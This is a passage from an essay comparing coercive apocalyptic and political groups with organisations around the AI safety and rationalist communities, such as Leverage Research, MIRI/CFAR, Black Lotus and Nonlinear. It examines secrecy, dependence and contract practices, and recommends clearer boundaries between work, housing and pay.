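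Opponents sometimes have to act, as they did with Koresh, who was sexually abusing underage girls. But the siege suggests that anyone dealing with a closed group should avoid making life worse for those still inside when one member leaves.

### Three groups that killed and one that did not

Peoples Temple fits both accounts well. Its leader, Jim Jones, moved about a thousand members of his racially mixed church from California to Jonestown, a settlement in Guyana. Relatives and former members accused him of abuse and of holding people against their will. In November 1978 the American congressman Leo Ryan flew in to investigate, and about fifteen residents asked to go home with him. Temple gunmen killed Ryan and four others at the airstrip. More than 900 people, about 300 of them children, died in the settlement that day in what Hall calls murders and mass suicide. Wessinger identifies the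 ultimate concern at Jonestown as keeping the community together by any means, so the departure of about fifteen people, few for a group that size, threatened what it valued most.

Aum Shinrikyo is a harder case. On 20 March 1995, members of this Japanese group released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway and killed more than a dozen people. Hall calls it a warring sect, meaning one that sees itself as fighting the final battle. Only an inner circle knew about the weapons, while ordinary members believed they were learning Buddhist self-discipline to survive a coming war. The police were preparing to raid the group, so escalation helps explain the timing of the attack.

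It explains the beginning of Aum's violence less well. In 1989 Aum members killed a fellow member who wanted to leave, and later that year they killed a lawyer who was helping members' families, along with his wife and baby son. Aum's opponents at that point were mainly some worried parents, their lawyer and a magazine. *Fragile Millennial Groups* lists dissidents inside a group among the possible targets of its violence, and the member who wanted to leave was one of Aum's first victims.

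Thirty-nine members of Heaven's Gate died together in California in March 1997. They were not under siege and had little quarrel with the outside world. They believed a comet's arrival was the sign that a spacecraft was coming for them. Hall treats this as a separate, mystical path to violence, in which members come to see death as a passage to something higher. Wessinger's fragile type fits only partly, because the group had internal strain but little outside pressure. The strain arose because the founders had taught that followers would leave Earth in their living bodies, and then one of the two founders died in 1985. A quiet group on good terms with its neighbours can still be in danger if its members have lived together for twenty years and cut off their families.

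The Millerites held beliefs as extreme as any of these. William Miller, a farmer and Baptist preacher from New York State, calculated from the Bible that Christ would return around 1843. His followers eventually settled on 22 October 1844, and tens of thousands of Americans waited for the world to end that day. Some had left their crops in the fields, and mobs had broken up some of their meetings. When nothing happened, many returned to ordinary life and others founded new churches, including the Seventh-day Adventists.

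The Millerites had a deadline, the highest possible stakes and a low opinion of the unconverted, but they killed nobody. Most of them lived in their own homes among neighbours who didn't share the belief. Anyone with a Bible could check Miller's arithmetic, and critics did so in print. Their doctrine gave them nothing to do but preach and wait, so they didn't think they had to defeat an enemy to be saved. In the three groups that killed, members lived under their leaders' control, and leaving was difficult or felt like damnation. Four cases are too few to prove that these differences were decisive, especially as scholars study three of them because people died.

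### A party without a prophecy

Thirteen women founded the Democratic Workers Party in San Francisco in 1974 under Marlene Dixon, a Marxist professor. The party was secular and set no date for the revolution it was preparing for, which its founders did not expect to see in their lifetimes. Janja Lalich, whose theory of bounded choice draws on the party, was a full-time member for ten years.

By Lalich's account, members worked until late at night almost every day and gave up most of their income. They cancelled medical appointments and their own weddings, and missed their parents' funerals. They compared themselves to resistance fighters in the Second World War and felt guilty about complaining. Meetings could last eighteen hours, and members spent much of that time criticising one another. When one founder questioned why the group always had to follow Dixon, the others expelled her, and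 a squad of women who had been her comrades days earlier followed her home and ransacked her belongings. On another occasion, members beat two recently expelled people in front of their child.

Dixon could not have done this alone. Her second-in-command knew every member's history, ran the trials and the discipline board, and told founders who mentioned Dixon's drinking to keep quiet. One ordinary member later wrote that nearly all of them had led a session denouncing somebody, and that part of her had enjoyed it. In late 1985, while Dixon was away, the other leaders began to talk frankly with each other. About two weeks later, roughly a hundred members voted unanimously to expel her and dissolve the party.

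Lalich held leading positions in the party and wrote her account after a painful break with it. She relies on party documents, interviews with former members and her own memory. But an appraisal by another left-wing group, in the Encyclopedia of Anti-Revisionism On-Line, also describes a cult-like internal life and calls the party's dissolution a release for the remaining members. Lalich reports beatings and threats with guns but no killings, so the party is evidence about coercion but not about mass death. The Khmer Rouge are a much larger case. They killed about two million Cambodians in the name of a perfect communist society, and Wessinger counts them as a revolutionary millennial movement.

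### Five mechanisms

Five habits of thought recur in these histories. Each can begin with a reasonable belief about an emergency, so it is useful to compare the groups with people who handle emergencies for a living.

The stakes can seem so high that no personal sacrifice is too great. Members of the Democratic Workers Party missed funerals for this reason, and the groups Wessinger calls fragile use violence to protect a goal that they think outweighs everything else. The evidence that high stakes alone make a group dangerous is weak. Believing that eternity was at stake did not make the Millerites dangerous, and many millions of people today believe in hell and still take time off. The harm comes when somebody justifies every demand by the importance of the whole cause, rather than by what that demand would achieve. A mountain rescue leader, by contrast, calls off a search when the avalanche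 risk gets too high, even though a climber may be dying on the slope, because she weighs what the next hour of searching is likely to achieve against the danger to her team.

A deadline leaves less time to think. At the last meeting in Jonestown, a member named Christine Miller argued for staying alive and asked about alternatives. Jones told her it was too late, and others in the crowd shouted her down. Members of Heaven's Gate killed themselves while the comet was in the sky. But the Democratic Workers Party controlled its members without a deadline, and Martin lost followers each time a saucer failed to arrive, so a deadline can also weaken a leader's control when it passes.

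Good emergency teams separate the decisions that can't wait from those that can. A research director may have to decide this afternoon whether to warn the public about a dangerous model, but members can take longer to decide whether to leave university or lend the director their savings. Wessinger borrows the term "managed millennialism" from Jacqueline Stone, a scholar of Japanese religions, for the expectation that the great change will come soon enough for people's own efforts to matter, but not so soon that it disrupts daily life or their duties to others.

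Leaders may also claim that only their group can help. Laughead told some teenage visitors that only 144,000 people would be saved, and looked each of them in the eye as he pointed out how select that was. Members of the Democratic Workers Party believed that without them the United States would have no political left. This claim probably does more than the first two to keep people from leaving, since someone who thinks several groups are doing useful work can resign from one and join another. The evidence comes mostly from former members' accounts of why they stayed, and people don't always know their own reasons. An AI safety director who welcomed help, as a fire chief welcomes crews from the next county, would write handover notes, share results with rival teams and give a good reference to a researcher who wanted to join one of them.

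Danger can also become a reason for secrecy. Aum's ordinary members did not know about its weapons, so they could not object to them. The founders of the Democratic Workers Party called Dixon from a series of phone booths because they feared the police. Her deputy used the same fear to silence talk about her drinking, saying the state could exploit it. *Cults of our Hegemony* describes the O, a second left-wing group, which grew out of a fight over food cooperatives in Minneapolis. Its leaders controlled whom members could have relationships and children with, and members communicated only by memo.

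Of the five mechanisms, secrecy has perhaps the clearest evidence behind it, because it directly excluded the people who might have stopped the harm. But some secrets in AI safety are legitimate. A researcher who finds a way to make a model give instructions for a biological weapon should not post the method online. A laboratory that handles dangerous viruses has the same difficulty, and it can restrict access to its protocols while still reporting a technician's injury to a regulator. Whether a secret is legitimate depends on what it covers. Technical details may need protection, but working on a hazardous subject doesn't justify a group's hiding its leader's drinking, its staff's hours or its finances.

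Finally, members may come to believe that outsiders can't see the truth. Laughead compared the newspapers' mockery of him to the crucifixion. Hall observes that when opponents move against an apocalyptic group, the group cites their action as support for its ideology, so criticism can strengthen the belief it was meant to weaken. Members aren't always wrong about outsiders, as the FBI's conduct at Waco shows, but it is a mistake to assume that someone who is wrong about one subject is wrong about every other. A sister who thinks that AI risk is nonsense can still notice that a researcher has stopped eating properly, perhaps sooner than colleagues who have the same problem. Aviation investigators and hospital review boards bring in people from outside the team because its members have got used to how things are done.

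Nobody knows how often peaceful groups have all five habits, because researchers don't study contented groups with grand ideas and a few secrets. Like the checklists, the five habits are therefore more useful for deciding what to ask about a group than for predicting what it will do.

### How far the comparison with AI safety holds

The AI safety community's predictions, unlike those of Martin's circle, rest on something closer to a shared authority than to a private revelation, in the terms of *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*. Martin alone received her messages, and her followers could only accept or reject them. A newcomer to AI safety can read the arguments that a very capable system might resist being switched off, repeat some of the experiments and look up critics' replies. Surveys of AI researchers indicate that the worry also extends well beyond the community.

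Some forecasts in existential-risk research can be checked publicly, such as a prediction that AI will be able to do a certain job by a certain year. This is only a partial check, because the most important forecast, the probability of extinction, is much harder to test. If a researcher gives extinction a 5% chance and humanity survives, survival is the outcome she thought most likely. A group could be wrong about when several AI capabilities would arrive without changing its estimate of the risk of extinction.

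Members of the community also disagree openly and widely about how likely extinction is and what to do about it. No one person can settle these questions for everyone, whereas Dixon decided what counted as correct in her party.

Members of existential-risk research communities may see their mission as preventing human extinction. Even if they are right about the danger, stakes that large can make an ordinary complaint about a landlord seem petty. Outside checks are also weak in parts of these communities, because members' money, jobs and friendships often depend on the same small circle of people.

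The comparison is most useful when applied to a single house or team. The community's published arguments do little to protect a recruit whose leader claims special insights and whose group allows no visitors and forbids members to discuss its work. Brennan links the violence to the Zizians, a small group, and most AI safety researchers had nothing to do with it. An assessor should therefore ask whether members can check the leader's claims against public sources, and how the group has treated those who did.

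AI safety also has something in common with what Wessinger calls avertive belief, in which people expect a catastrophe and think they can prevent it. Her examples include groups that prayed the rosary or chanted to prevent disaster, and some that used violence. Unlike the Millerites, who could only wait for Christ, people who believe they can prevent the end always have more to do. If the end doesn't come, their group can take the credit, as Martin's did when it announced that its light had stopped the flood. An AI safety group might one day claim to have prevented a catastrophe and be right, but its members will be able to judge the claim only if the group wrote down in advance what its work was supposed to change, and by when.

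## What went wrong at Leverage Research, Black Lotus and around MIRI and CFAR

Some of the best-documented cases of harm near the AI safety community come from Leverage Research, the Burning Man camp Black Lotus, and the circle around Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), both in Berkeley. CFAR teaches reasoning techniques at workshops. Nearly all the evidence comes from participants and their friends, who wrote online or spoke to an interviewer, often years later and sometimes anonymously. They contradict each other on important points, partly because they knew different teams at different times.

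### Trainers and theories at Leverage Research

Geoff Anders started Leverage Research in 2011. The organisation's draft history (Leverage Research, 2023) gives a peak size of 45 people and a cost of $3.8 million over eight and a half years for its non-profit side. It hired from effective altruism and the rationalist community, but it was not an AI safety organisation. Its researchers considered working on artificial general intelligence but decided it was too risky.

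They settled on psychology instead. They reasoned that if they understood people well enough, they could improve themselves, which would help them understand people even better. In the discussion under *Zoe Curzi’s Experience with Leverage Research*, someone who had spent a couple of months at Leverage in 2014 described the plan as turning members into figures like Elon Musk, who would take over the world. This visitor estimated that people worked about 80 hours a week.

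The research began from Connection Theory, which Anders devised in 2008 to explain how beliefs and goals produce behavior. In "charting", researchers drew a person's beliefs as boxes joined by arrows, for instance to find the beliefs behind a habit of insulting oneself, and then looked for one they could change. From 2014 they also used "belief reporting", in which someone firmly intends to tell the truth and then says what she really believes. Brennan writes that this could go wrong if, for example, a member reported that she did not love her partner and ended the relationship, when she had only been irritated with him that day.

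In 2021 someone using the name BayAreaHuman posted *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0*, a list of claims about the project. The author was friends with several members but had never belonged to Leverage or felt harmed by it. According to the list, Leverage expected paid members to undergo charting or debugging with a supervisory trainer who both judged their work and did therapy on them, a clear dual relationship.

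*My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021), by former MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor, quotes Zoe Curzi's account of her time at Leverage Research from 2017 to 2019. Curzi wrote that trainers did deep psychological work, known as debugging, with their housemates, their friends and people whose funding they helped decide. Members mostly debugged those below them and never their superiors, so the people with the most power over others disclosed the least to them.

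A former employee, also writing anonymously, disputed much of this. In this person's experience, training was optional, members could choose or refuse a trainer, and trainers did not evaluate performance or decide pay. The employee had changed trainers several times without trouble and said that one session had lastingly reduced their social anxiety. But the employee could not speak for two small groups whose members were expected to train each other. Leverage let its teams run themselves, so both accounts may be accurate for different teams.

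The accounts differ similarly on housing and secrecy. The anonymous list describes a Leverage-run apartment building in Oakland where perhaps half the members lived and new members felt especially encouraged to live. It also describes an agreement that barred members from publishing almost anything, and a stern reprimand for one person who started a personal blog on unrelated subjects without permission. The former employee moved out of the building soon after arriving, and nobody seemed bothered. This employee remembered a policy that allowed personal blogs and was looser than some ordinary companies' confidentiality agreements.

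From April 2012, Leverage's secrecy policies were meant to protect members' privacy and keep others from misusing its research, because nobody knew how powerful a cycle of self-improvement might become. But the more important a group thinks its discoveries are, the more reason it has to hide them, and outsiders then can't point out that they are ordinary or wrong. Leverage Research now counts a lack of public engagement and a disdain for conventional wisdom among its mistakes.

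BayAreaHuman also reported a belief within the group that only Leverage had a workable plan to save the world, so nobody could do it by working elsewhere. A supervisor told Curzi that Anders was probably the best philosopher who had ever lived, better than Kant. The former employee believed neither claim, felt no pressure to, and openly gave money to other organisations while working there.

### The break-up in 2019

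People who otherwise disagree about Leverage say its last two years were its worst. In 2018 some teams began what they called "intention research". It grew out of "bodywork", in which trainers directed a person's attention with a light touch, and progressed to reading each other's unspoken signals in detail. Brennan reports that researchers came to think that mental processes could spread between people through tiny facial expressions. They called these processes "demons", at first as a metaphor. Over time, many became convinced that the occult was a real way to manipulate the subconscious. Even deciding whose turn it was to collect the groceries required working around someone's beliefs about magic. Factions eventually used occult rituals against each other.

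*Threads Roundup*, by a former worker at Reserve, a cryptocurrency company that Leverage members had founded, describes conduct between the factions that "bordered on psychological warfare". People who had never joined were also afraid. The writer's housemate, who was dating a former member, said that the writer contained an "object", meaning a harmful idea that could spread like an infection. The housemate later claimed to have felt the writer attack while the writer was eating breakfast. The two made increasingly strict rules to keep apart, until they could not be in the same room, and both moved out a month later. The writer had sworn not to tell anyone about the object, even people who might be harmed by not knowing.

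Anders dissolved the project in June 2019, when some researchers seemed to be suffering from the intention research. Staff got a month's notice, and some also got a little money. Leverage Research also blames inexperienced managers and a breakdown of cooperation between teams. One former member credited Anders with ending the project once he saw that he couldn't handle it. Members had relied on Leverage for income, friends and a plan for their lives, and they lost much of this at once. Cathleen, its former head of operations, wrote a long defence of the project, but Leverage counts her among the few people who had very negative experiences.

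After Curzi's account appeared, Leverage held an inquiry led by Matthew Fallshaw, a board member of its sister company Paradigm, and published the report in April 2022. According to the summary quoted in LessWrong's *Leverage Research*, the inquiry contacted 45 current and former team members and interviewed 15. Almost all of the 15 reported positive experiences overall, though most had also had some very difficult periods. The inquiry estimated that three to five of about 43 members, or 7% to 12%, had very negative experiences.

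This estimate depends heavily on what 15 people knew about everyone else. According to *Threads Roundup*, people with largely negative experiences refused to speak to the investigators, which the writer took as a sign that they no longer trusted Leverage. The writer still found the estimate plausible. An inquiry led by a sister company's director is likely to miss the people with the most to complain about, even if he is entirely fair. Leverage disputes much of Curzi's account, but most interviewees believed she was honestly describing her own experience and that others had been through something similar. Her former colleagues' good memories are not evidence against her, since a trainer who harmed one member may have helped another.

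Information about the agreement Leverage asked people to sign at the end was also unreliable. Curzi wrote that Anders had told her everyone else had signed, but BayAreaHuman quotes an email in which Fallshaw put the number at "just over half".

### Secrecy and psychosis around MIRI and CFAR

Taylor worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017. She had turned down a better-paid job at Google because she thought AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, was more important. She enjoyed the research and does not regret her choice. She published her account after reading a claim that established rationalist communities had excellent norms that prevented what Curzi described. Taylor thought this was false and that most of what people condemned at Leverage had also happened around MIRI and CFAR between 2017 and 2019.

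Taylor dates the change to early 2017, when MIRI's and CFAR's leaders came to expect human-level AI much sooner. MIRI became secretive, and researchers were told not to ask each other about their work. They were supposed to discuss their projects with an executive, who could connect people working on similar things. People also discouraged her from publishing a blog post that estimated when AI would arrive, arguing that open discussion might make it arrive earlier.

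MIRI had a better reason for some secrecy than Leverage did, because a real advance in AI could be dangerous in the wrong hands. But the same reason was also used to justify secrecy about when advanced AI might arrive. Taylor disagreed with her colleagues about these timelines, and the secrecy made it hard for her to argue the point in public or even to object to the secrecy itself.

In October 2017 Taylor had a psychotic break after taking psychedelic drugs to try to fix several deep mental problems at once. She came to believe that she was evil and had destroyed parts of the world with demonic powers, and for several days she was catatonic, afraid that moving would hurt someone. She spent a week or two in a psychiatric hospital and two more weeks in a halfway house, then was severely depressed for months. Taylor finds it unsurprising that she came to believe her own thoughts could destroy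 the world, since people had encouraged her for over a year to consider that a blog post might help to do so.

Taylor knew of at least three other people in the circle who entered psychiatric hospitals, and at least one of them had also worked at MIRI. She concedes that some of those who broke down were not employees, which makes it hard to hold either organisation responsible.

A commenter who identified as a psychiatrist replied that she had blamed the wrong people. The commenter wrote that most or perhaps all of those who became psychotic had belonged to the Zizians or to an informal circle around a former head of MIRI. That circle allegedly taught that ordinary society was corrupt, encouraged people to take psychedelics, and discouraged them from seeking psychiatric help. The commenter admitted to having no hard evidence for all of these points.

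The two also disagreed about what would have helped. Taylor thought Leverage handled strange experiences better because its members could discuss them openly, while people around MIRI and CFAR who raised the same ideas were called crazy and became isolated. The commenter thought MIRI had been right to worry, and that psychosis is nearly always a medical emergency. Taylor's favourable view of Leverage is partly a guess, based on there being no known hospital admissions there, and Curzi described a member having a psychotic break. An organisation can both listen to a frightened colleague and get her to a doctor.

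The emergency can be hard to recognise in a group that welcomes odd ideas. Another commenter recalled an acquaintance who said that God was talking to him through his cereal box. A mutual friend had also heard this and took it for a metaphor. In a house where people talk about demons as a model of the mind, they might mistake a similar remark for research.

Nobody can tell from these accounts what made Taylor or the others ill. Fear, lost sleep and drugs could each have contributed, and some of them might have become ill anyway. Psychotic disorders often begin in early adulthood, the age at which these communities recruit. Brennan adds that people with serious problems are especially drawn to the promise that better thinking can solve them. An investigator would need to know how many people were in the circle, and how vulnerable they already were, to judge whether four hospital admissions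 were more than expected.

Colleagues also disputed some of Taylor's parallels with Leverage. A CFAR instructor had told her that the idea was for people to improve themselves until they became Elon Musk. Anna Salamon, who headed CFAR at the time, answered that this was some people's plan, but that colleagues usually accepted people who did not change. Taylor had also described a MIRI plan in which a small group would use AI to take control of the world's future. Nate Soares of MIRI replied that the group need not have been MIRI, and that this plan was only an example. The visitor to Leverage in 2014 had seen several of these organisations and scored them by how far they distorted people's sense of reality. Leverage scored about 9 and the others no more than about 7, which is still worrying, though these scores are one person's impressions.

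Taylor's account of debugging at CFAR is harder to dismiss. She had heard that discussions of staff disputes, which could end in somebody leaving, turned into debugging sessions. A person in that position would have to wonder whether her colleagues were trying to help her or to win the argument. Brennan agrees that CFAR occasionally blurred the lines between curriculum development, management and therapy, but finds important differences from Leverage. CFAR mostly tried its techniques on outside volunteers for about an hour each, and dropped those that did not seem to leave people better off. Even so, a former CFAR curriculum director could not believe that a staff event about the organization's past would be safe to attend, and so declined the invitation.

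### Black Lotus and its leader's promise

Brent Dill led Black Lotus, which had no research programme. Members used several shared frameworks, including one from the role-playing game *Mage: The Ascension*, to free themselves from social convention and act more boldly. They gave Dill a great deal of control over their lives because he supposedly understood the frameworks best.

Dill also taught that people were selfish and constantly deceived themselves and each other. He said that men did nearly everything to get sex, and women to get resources for their children. When someone outside the camp made a choice, he explained the selfish reason behind it. When an outsider was popular or respected, he pointed out how that person exploited the weak, or he made something up.

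A theory like this can protect a leader because it implies that a friend who warns a member about the camp must want something, which makes the warning easy to dismiss. The member may also start to distrust her own objections, since the theory applies to her too. One person told Brennan that this outlook was the worst harm of Black Lotus, worse than the sexual boundary violations or the pressure to take drugs. It took this person a long time to trust other people again.

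The theory made outsiders look worthless. Dill himself seemed invaluable because of what he promised to achieve once his depression lifted. Brennan suggests that the devotion he sought included sex. Followers could not check whether he deserved this devotion, because the achievements all lay in the future and his depression explained the delay.

Some members also benefited from Dill's leadership. One man had been stuck in a dead-end job for years when Dill told him he was smart and could take charge of building the camp. He was soon working sixteen-hour days leading a team of a dozen, and found he was good at it. Someone who owes a leader his first success may find it painful to believe an accusation against that leader. Brennan describes Dill as an alleged rapist, and CFAR later acknowledged serious failures in how it had dealt with him.

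### Whether beliefs or pressure did the harm

Brennan's interviewees, who included former partners, former clients and the father of Brennan's child's best friend, mostly blamed their groups' ideas for the harm. Brennan agrees, and connects this with rationalists' admiration for taking ideas seriously, which means acting on everything a belief implies, and for agency, which means pursuing one's goals even by unusual means. People who do normal things can rely on the experience of the many who did them before, but someone who runs her relationships by a new theory of psychology depends on the theory being right.

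Taylor told Brennan that distrust of experts can lead to obedience. Rationalists often conclude, sometimes correctly, that society and its experts are wrong about something important. Some then reason badly on their own. Others realise they can't do better themselves and look for somebody who can, so they end up deferring to a person whom nobody else checks.

A man accused of killing a witness against several Zizians seems to have had little contact with their leader except through her blog. His case is the strongest evidence that beliefs can do harm without group pressure. The other groups provide weaker evidence because their members experienced the beliefs and the pressure together.

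Singer and Stark, by contrast, attributed the harm mainly to what people do to each other. In their view, someone who is exhausted, cut off from her friends and dependent on the group for a home may come to accept almost any doctrine, so the doctrine explains little. Parts of Brennan's own material fit this view well. Trainers at Leverage broke people down in six-hour debugging sessions, and could not sleep because of panic attacks that their own sessions had caused. Members began to take the talk of demons seriously only after they had lived and worked together for years. At Black Lotus, members held the same ideas whether or not Dill was present, but one interviewee thought the camp would have been fine without him.

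The interviewees' agreement about beliefs may also reflect that they are rationalists, who care a great deal about ideas. A person who explains most things by ideas will probably explain her own mistreatment that way. A researcher who studies sleep loss and isolation will likewise find plenty of both. The accounts best fit a combination of beliefs and conditions such as these. The theory of demons gave Leverage's factions something to fight over, and members who spent nearly all their time together had few friends outside the group who might have told them it was absurd.

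Brennan's comparison of how groups spent their days may be more useful in practice. A person in or close to one of the dysfunctional groups remembered tense ten-hour conversations about whether eating the last chip signalled an intention to let down one's comrades. Members of a shared house called Benton House remembered learning to drive, writing a novel, helping someone to immigrate and scrambling about thirty eggs in a wok. Brennan concludes that rationalist groups do better the more they work on something outside themselves and the less they talk at length about psychology and their own relationships.

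Leverage comes closest to a test of this, because its teams shared an employer and a founder. Teams with practical goals did better, and both Brennan and *Threads Roundup* single out Reserve as one that worked reasonably well. A team trying to launch a currency finds out whether it has succeeded, while a team trying to remove a colleague's hidden resentment may never know. After five hours of discussion, a small quarrel can also feel enormous and impossible to solve.

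But members were not assigned to these teams at random. More stable people may have preferred to work on the cryptocurrency, and a team that is already quarrelling will spend more time discussing its relationships. Practical work also did not protect everyone. Black Lotus built a camp in the desert every year it went to the festival, and MIRI's researchers were working on mathematics when Taylor became afraid to write about AI.

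### The conditions compared

The table sets out which conditions people reported in each case. "Not reported" means only that nobody in these accounts mentions the condition.

| Condition | Leverage Research | MIRI and CFAR | Black Lotus | Benton House |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A mission to save the world | Present | Present | Mainly through the leader's promised achievements | Present |
| Shared housing | About half of members, in a building Leverage ran | Not reported as an employer's arrangement | At the festival | Present |
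| Mixing of management and therapy | Reported by Curzi, disputed by a former employee | Reported by Taylor; Brennan says it happened occasionally | The leader both ran the camp and interpreted people's motives | Not reported |
| Long sessions on members' psychology | Present in some teams | Taylor reports frequent debugging; Brennan found no eight-hour sessions | Present | Not reported |
| Secrecy rules | Present, but their strictness is disputed | Present at MIRI | Not reported | Not reported |
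| Deference to one person | Disputed | Disputed | Present | Not reported |
| Practical work with visible results | Present in some teams | Present, though MIRI kept some of it secret | Present | Present |
| Drug use linked to harm | Not reported | Present in Taylor's case, but its role is disputed | Pressure to take drugs reported | Not reported |

Benton House had a similar mission to Leverage's, and its members also lived together, so these two conditions cannot explain the difference between the groups. Leverage stands out because people with power over their colleagues' jobs also probed those colleagues' minds, and because it restricted what members could say outside. An organisation could reasonably look for these two practices first. However, the evidence about Benton House consists of a few fond memories, and nobody has investigated it as closely as Leverage. A former resident with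 a grievance could supply several of the missing details.

### Why nobody knows how common such groups are

Rationalists have argued for years about whether their community produces more coercive groups than others do. Answering this would require counting the coercive groups and all the other groups, both in the community and elsewhere, using the same definition. The available numbers are not good enough for that comparison. In the discussion of *Zoe Curzi's Experience with Leverage Research*, someone guessed that there were about 50 small effective altruist and rationalist groups. Brennan's half-dozen strange groups would be 12% of these, but that figure means very little because some of the half-dozen seem to have been harmless, others no longer exist, and the 50 was a passing remark about a single year.

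There is also no firm baseline to compare it with. Taylor believes that start-ups in San Francisco regularly develop cult-like structures, and Brennan points to other groups in the area that became absorbed in their members' inner lives, but neither gives a count. A comparison with the whole population would be misleading, because young people who move to an expensive city for a cause, often without family nearby, may be at higher risk whatever the cause.

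Rationalists may also hear about more of their failures than other communities hear about theirs, because they write long public essays about their experiences and argue over them for years. After Curzi's account appeared, several people offered $100,000 for information about Leverage, at first only for negative information, according to LessWrong. Few people would pay for such information about a failed group in most other communities. But secrecy agreements and fear keep some cases hidden. BayAreaHuman posted anonymously partly to avoid becoming known as a critic of Leverage, and Taylor waited about four years to write about MIRI. Nobody knows which of these effects is larger.

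For a fair comparison, researchers would need to survey random samples of current and former members of rationalist houses, start-ups, churches and political groups. They would ask them all whether they could disagree with the leader, complain to someone outside and leave without losing their home or friends. No one who wrote about these cases had such a survey.

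## Keeping work, housing, money and relationships apart

People can come to depend on one organisation for nearly everything without anyone planning it. In Brennan's account of Leverage Research, living together looked like a reasonable way to save money. The organisation also supplied meals and transport and handled researchers' post. When members had mental health crises, colleagues stepped in to meet their needs. Managers disliked firing people, so they moved those who did not fit from team to team. Each of these decisions was inexpensive or kind, but many researchers ended up relying on the organisation for their work, home, friends, partner and sense of purpose, and some felt helpless after they left.

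A small quarrel can spread when work, housing and relationships overlap. If a researcher who rents from her manager and dates his housemate argues with him about a paper, she is also arguing with her landlord, and her partner may have to take a side. She may have lost track of her alternatives too, such as what a room elsewhere costs or which old friends could put her up. Even if nobody threatens her, she may keep quiet because she can see what she could lose by arguing.

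Brennan advises people to keep work, housing and therapy separate, and to be cautious about joining a high-demand group if they have nowhere else to go. A small field with little money can't always manage full separation, so its organisations have to decide which ties to cut and which to make safer.

### The Nonlinear dispute

Kat Woods and Emerson Spartz founded Nonlinear, an incubator for AI safety projects, in 2021. They were a couple, and Spartz's brother Drew worked with them. The three lived together and moved between rented homes in different countries once or twice a month, and Emerson Spartz paid for most of this with his own money. Two women, known publicly as Alice and Chloe, lived and travelled with them for parts of the time between November 2021 and July 2022.

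In September 2023 Ben Pace, who had managed a shared office for people in the community, published the women's allegations in *Sharing Information About Nonlinear* (2023). They said that the non-profit never legally employed them and gave them $1,000 a month plus rent, food and travel. They also said that the founders refused to let them live separately and advised them to avoid "low value people", including their own families. Alice had €700 in her account when she quit. Chloe drove on errands for a month or two without a licence. Both feared retaliation, and both said they needed months to recover. Pace told readers that he had looked for negative information, and he promised to pay each woman $5,000 after the post was published.

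The founders had asked Pace to wait a week while they collected evidence and threatened to sue if he refused, but he published anyway. In December 2023 Nonlinear answered with tables of claims and rebuttals and an appendix of about 200 pages. The founders said they had a written contract and a recorded interview in which they explained the pay to Chloe. They said Alice had a business that she told them earned about $3,000 a month, lived apart from them for two of her four months, and spent one month with her family. They also said that Chloe's boyfriend had stayed with them for two of her five months at their expense, and that her chores were part of the assistant's job she had applied for and took about 10% of her time. They attributed the women's distress to long-standing mental health problems, which outsiders can't check and which would not settle what anybody had agreed to. Pace replied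 that he wanted to correct any errors and planned to review which of his claims the founders had addressed.

Some of the founders' evidence is strong. If Alice did live elsewhere for two months, Pace was wrong to write that she could not. Other disagreements are about how to interpret the same events. Woods warned Alice that if the attacks on her continued, she would tell her own side, and that this would end Alice's career. Pace read this as a veiled threat, while the founders call it a fair warning to someone spreading falsehoods. Pace and the founders also still disagree about whether Woods asked Alice to carry illegal drugs across a border or to pick up legal medicine from a pharmacy.

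The disputes about money and status were much more avoidable. Alice moved in after talking with Emerson Spartz for about four hours at a conference and having a video call with Woods. According to Pace, Woods later saw her as an employee she managed, while Spartz saw her as a fellow traveller and the $1,000 a month as a generous gift. Alice believed she would control the money for a project she was building. The founders say she only managed the project, which had a budget of about $240,000. Woods regrets going three weeks without properly discussing work with her during the misunderstanding.

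Chloe's terms were set out more clearly in writing, but Nonlinear's documents date her contract six days after she started. The founders valued her package at about $70,000 a year. About $58,000 of that, or five-sixths, was travel, housing and other expenses, which she could not save or spend elsewhere. In a comment Pace published, she said she had wanted a legal salary so she could choose her own accommodation, meals and travel.

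A few signed terms, agreed before either woman travelled, would have prevented most of this part of the dispute:

- *Status*: whether she is an employee, a contractor or a guest, and which legal body she works for.
- *Pay*: a monthly sum sent to her own bank account, with benefits listed separately and not counted towards a promised salary.
- *Duties*: her hours, any housework, and any driving, which she does only with a valid licence.
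- *Expenses*: what the organisation covers, including medical care, and how soon it repays her.
- *Housing*: an allowance she can use to live elsewhere, and a ticket home whenever she asks for it.
- *Projects*: who controls the bank account, the name and the funds if the project becomes independent.

Such terms would not have stopped the founders and the women from disliking each other. But although the founders reject nearly all the allegations, they have stopped living with employees, made all jobs remote and dropped the pay arrangement. A commenter under Pace's post blamed "bad engineering" more than anyone's character, and argued that a community that tolerates vague boundaries should not act surprised when an experiment with such boundaries fails.

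### Contracts and pay

A strict organisation requires a signed contract before anyone starts work, travels or moves in, and pays entirely in cash. A lenient one lets a promising newcomer come along for a few weeks and counts room and board towards her pay. The lenient rule is attractive in a poorly funded field, because one large house costs less than six flats and an incubator waiting for a grant may be unable to promise anyone a year's salary. It can also give a chance to someone without credentials. But that person is usually the one a misunderstanding would harm most, and a two-page letter setting out the terms takes an hour to write.

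Organisations should therefore be strict about the contract and can be more relaxed about benefits, provided employees could afford to live elsewhere on their cash pay alone. Similarly, the International Labour Organization's 1949 convention on wages, which the United States has not ratified, lets employers pay part of a wage in kind but forbids them to restrict how workers spend their wages.

The arrangement is failing if two managers give different answers about whether someone is an employee, or if that person needs permission for ordinary purchases. Alice and Chloe told Pace that when one of them needed treatment in Puerto Rico, they drove from place to place for days looking for a low price, because they did not know whether Nonlinear would pay and hoped it would agree to a small bill.

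### Housing, and what field stations can teach about it

People at remote research stations have to live with their colleagues. *Enabling Fieldwork for All*, a 2026 safety framework for such work, notes that shared living spaces often blur professional and domestic life. Researchers have measured some of the harm.

Clancy, Nelson and colleagues (2014) questioned 666 field scientists online for the *Survey of Academic Field Experiences (SAFE)*. Of those who answered, 64% had experienced sexual remarks or similar harassment at a field site, and 21.7% had experienced unwanted sexual contact. Women reported more harassment than men (70% against 40%) and more unwanted contact (26% against 6%). More than 90% of the women and 70% of the men were trainees or employees when they were targeted. The people who targeted women were mostly senior to them in the team, while those who targeted men were more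 often their peers.

These figures do not estimate how common harassment is, because Clancy and colleagues recruited through social media and asked people to pass the survey on, and respondents knew the subject beforehand. That may have drawn in people with bad experiences, but several of the researchers' colleagues told them they would stay away because remembering was too painful.

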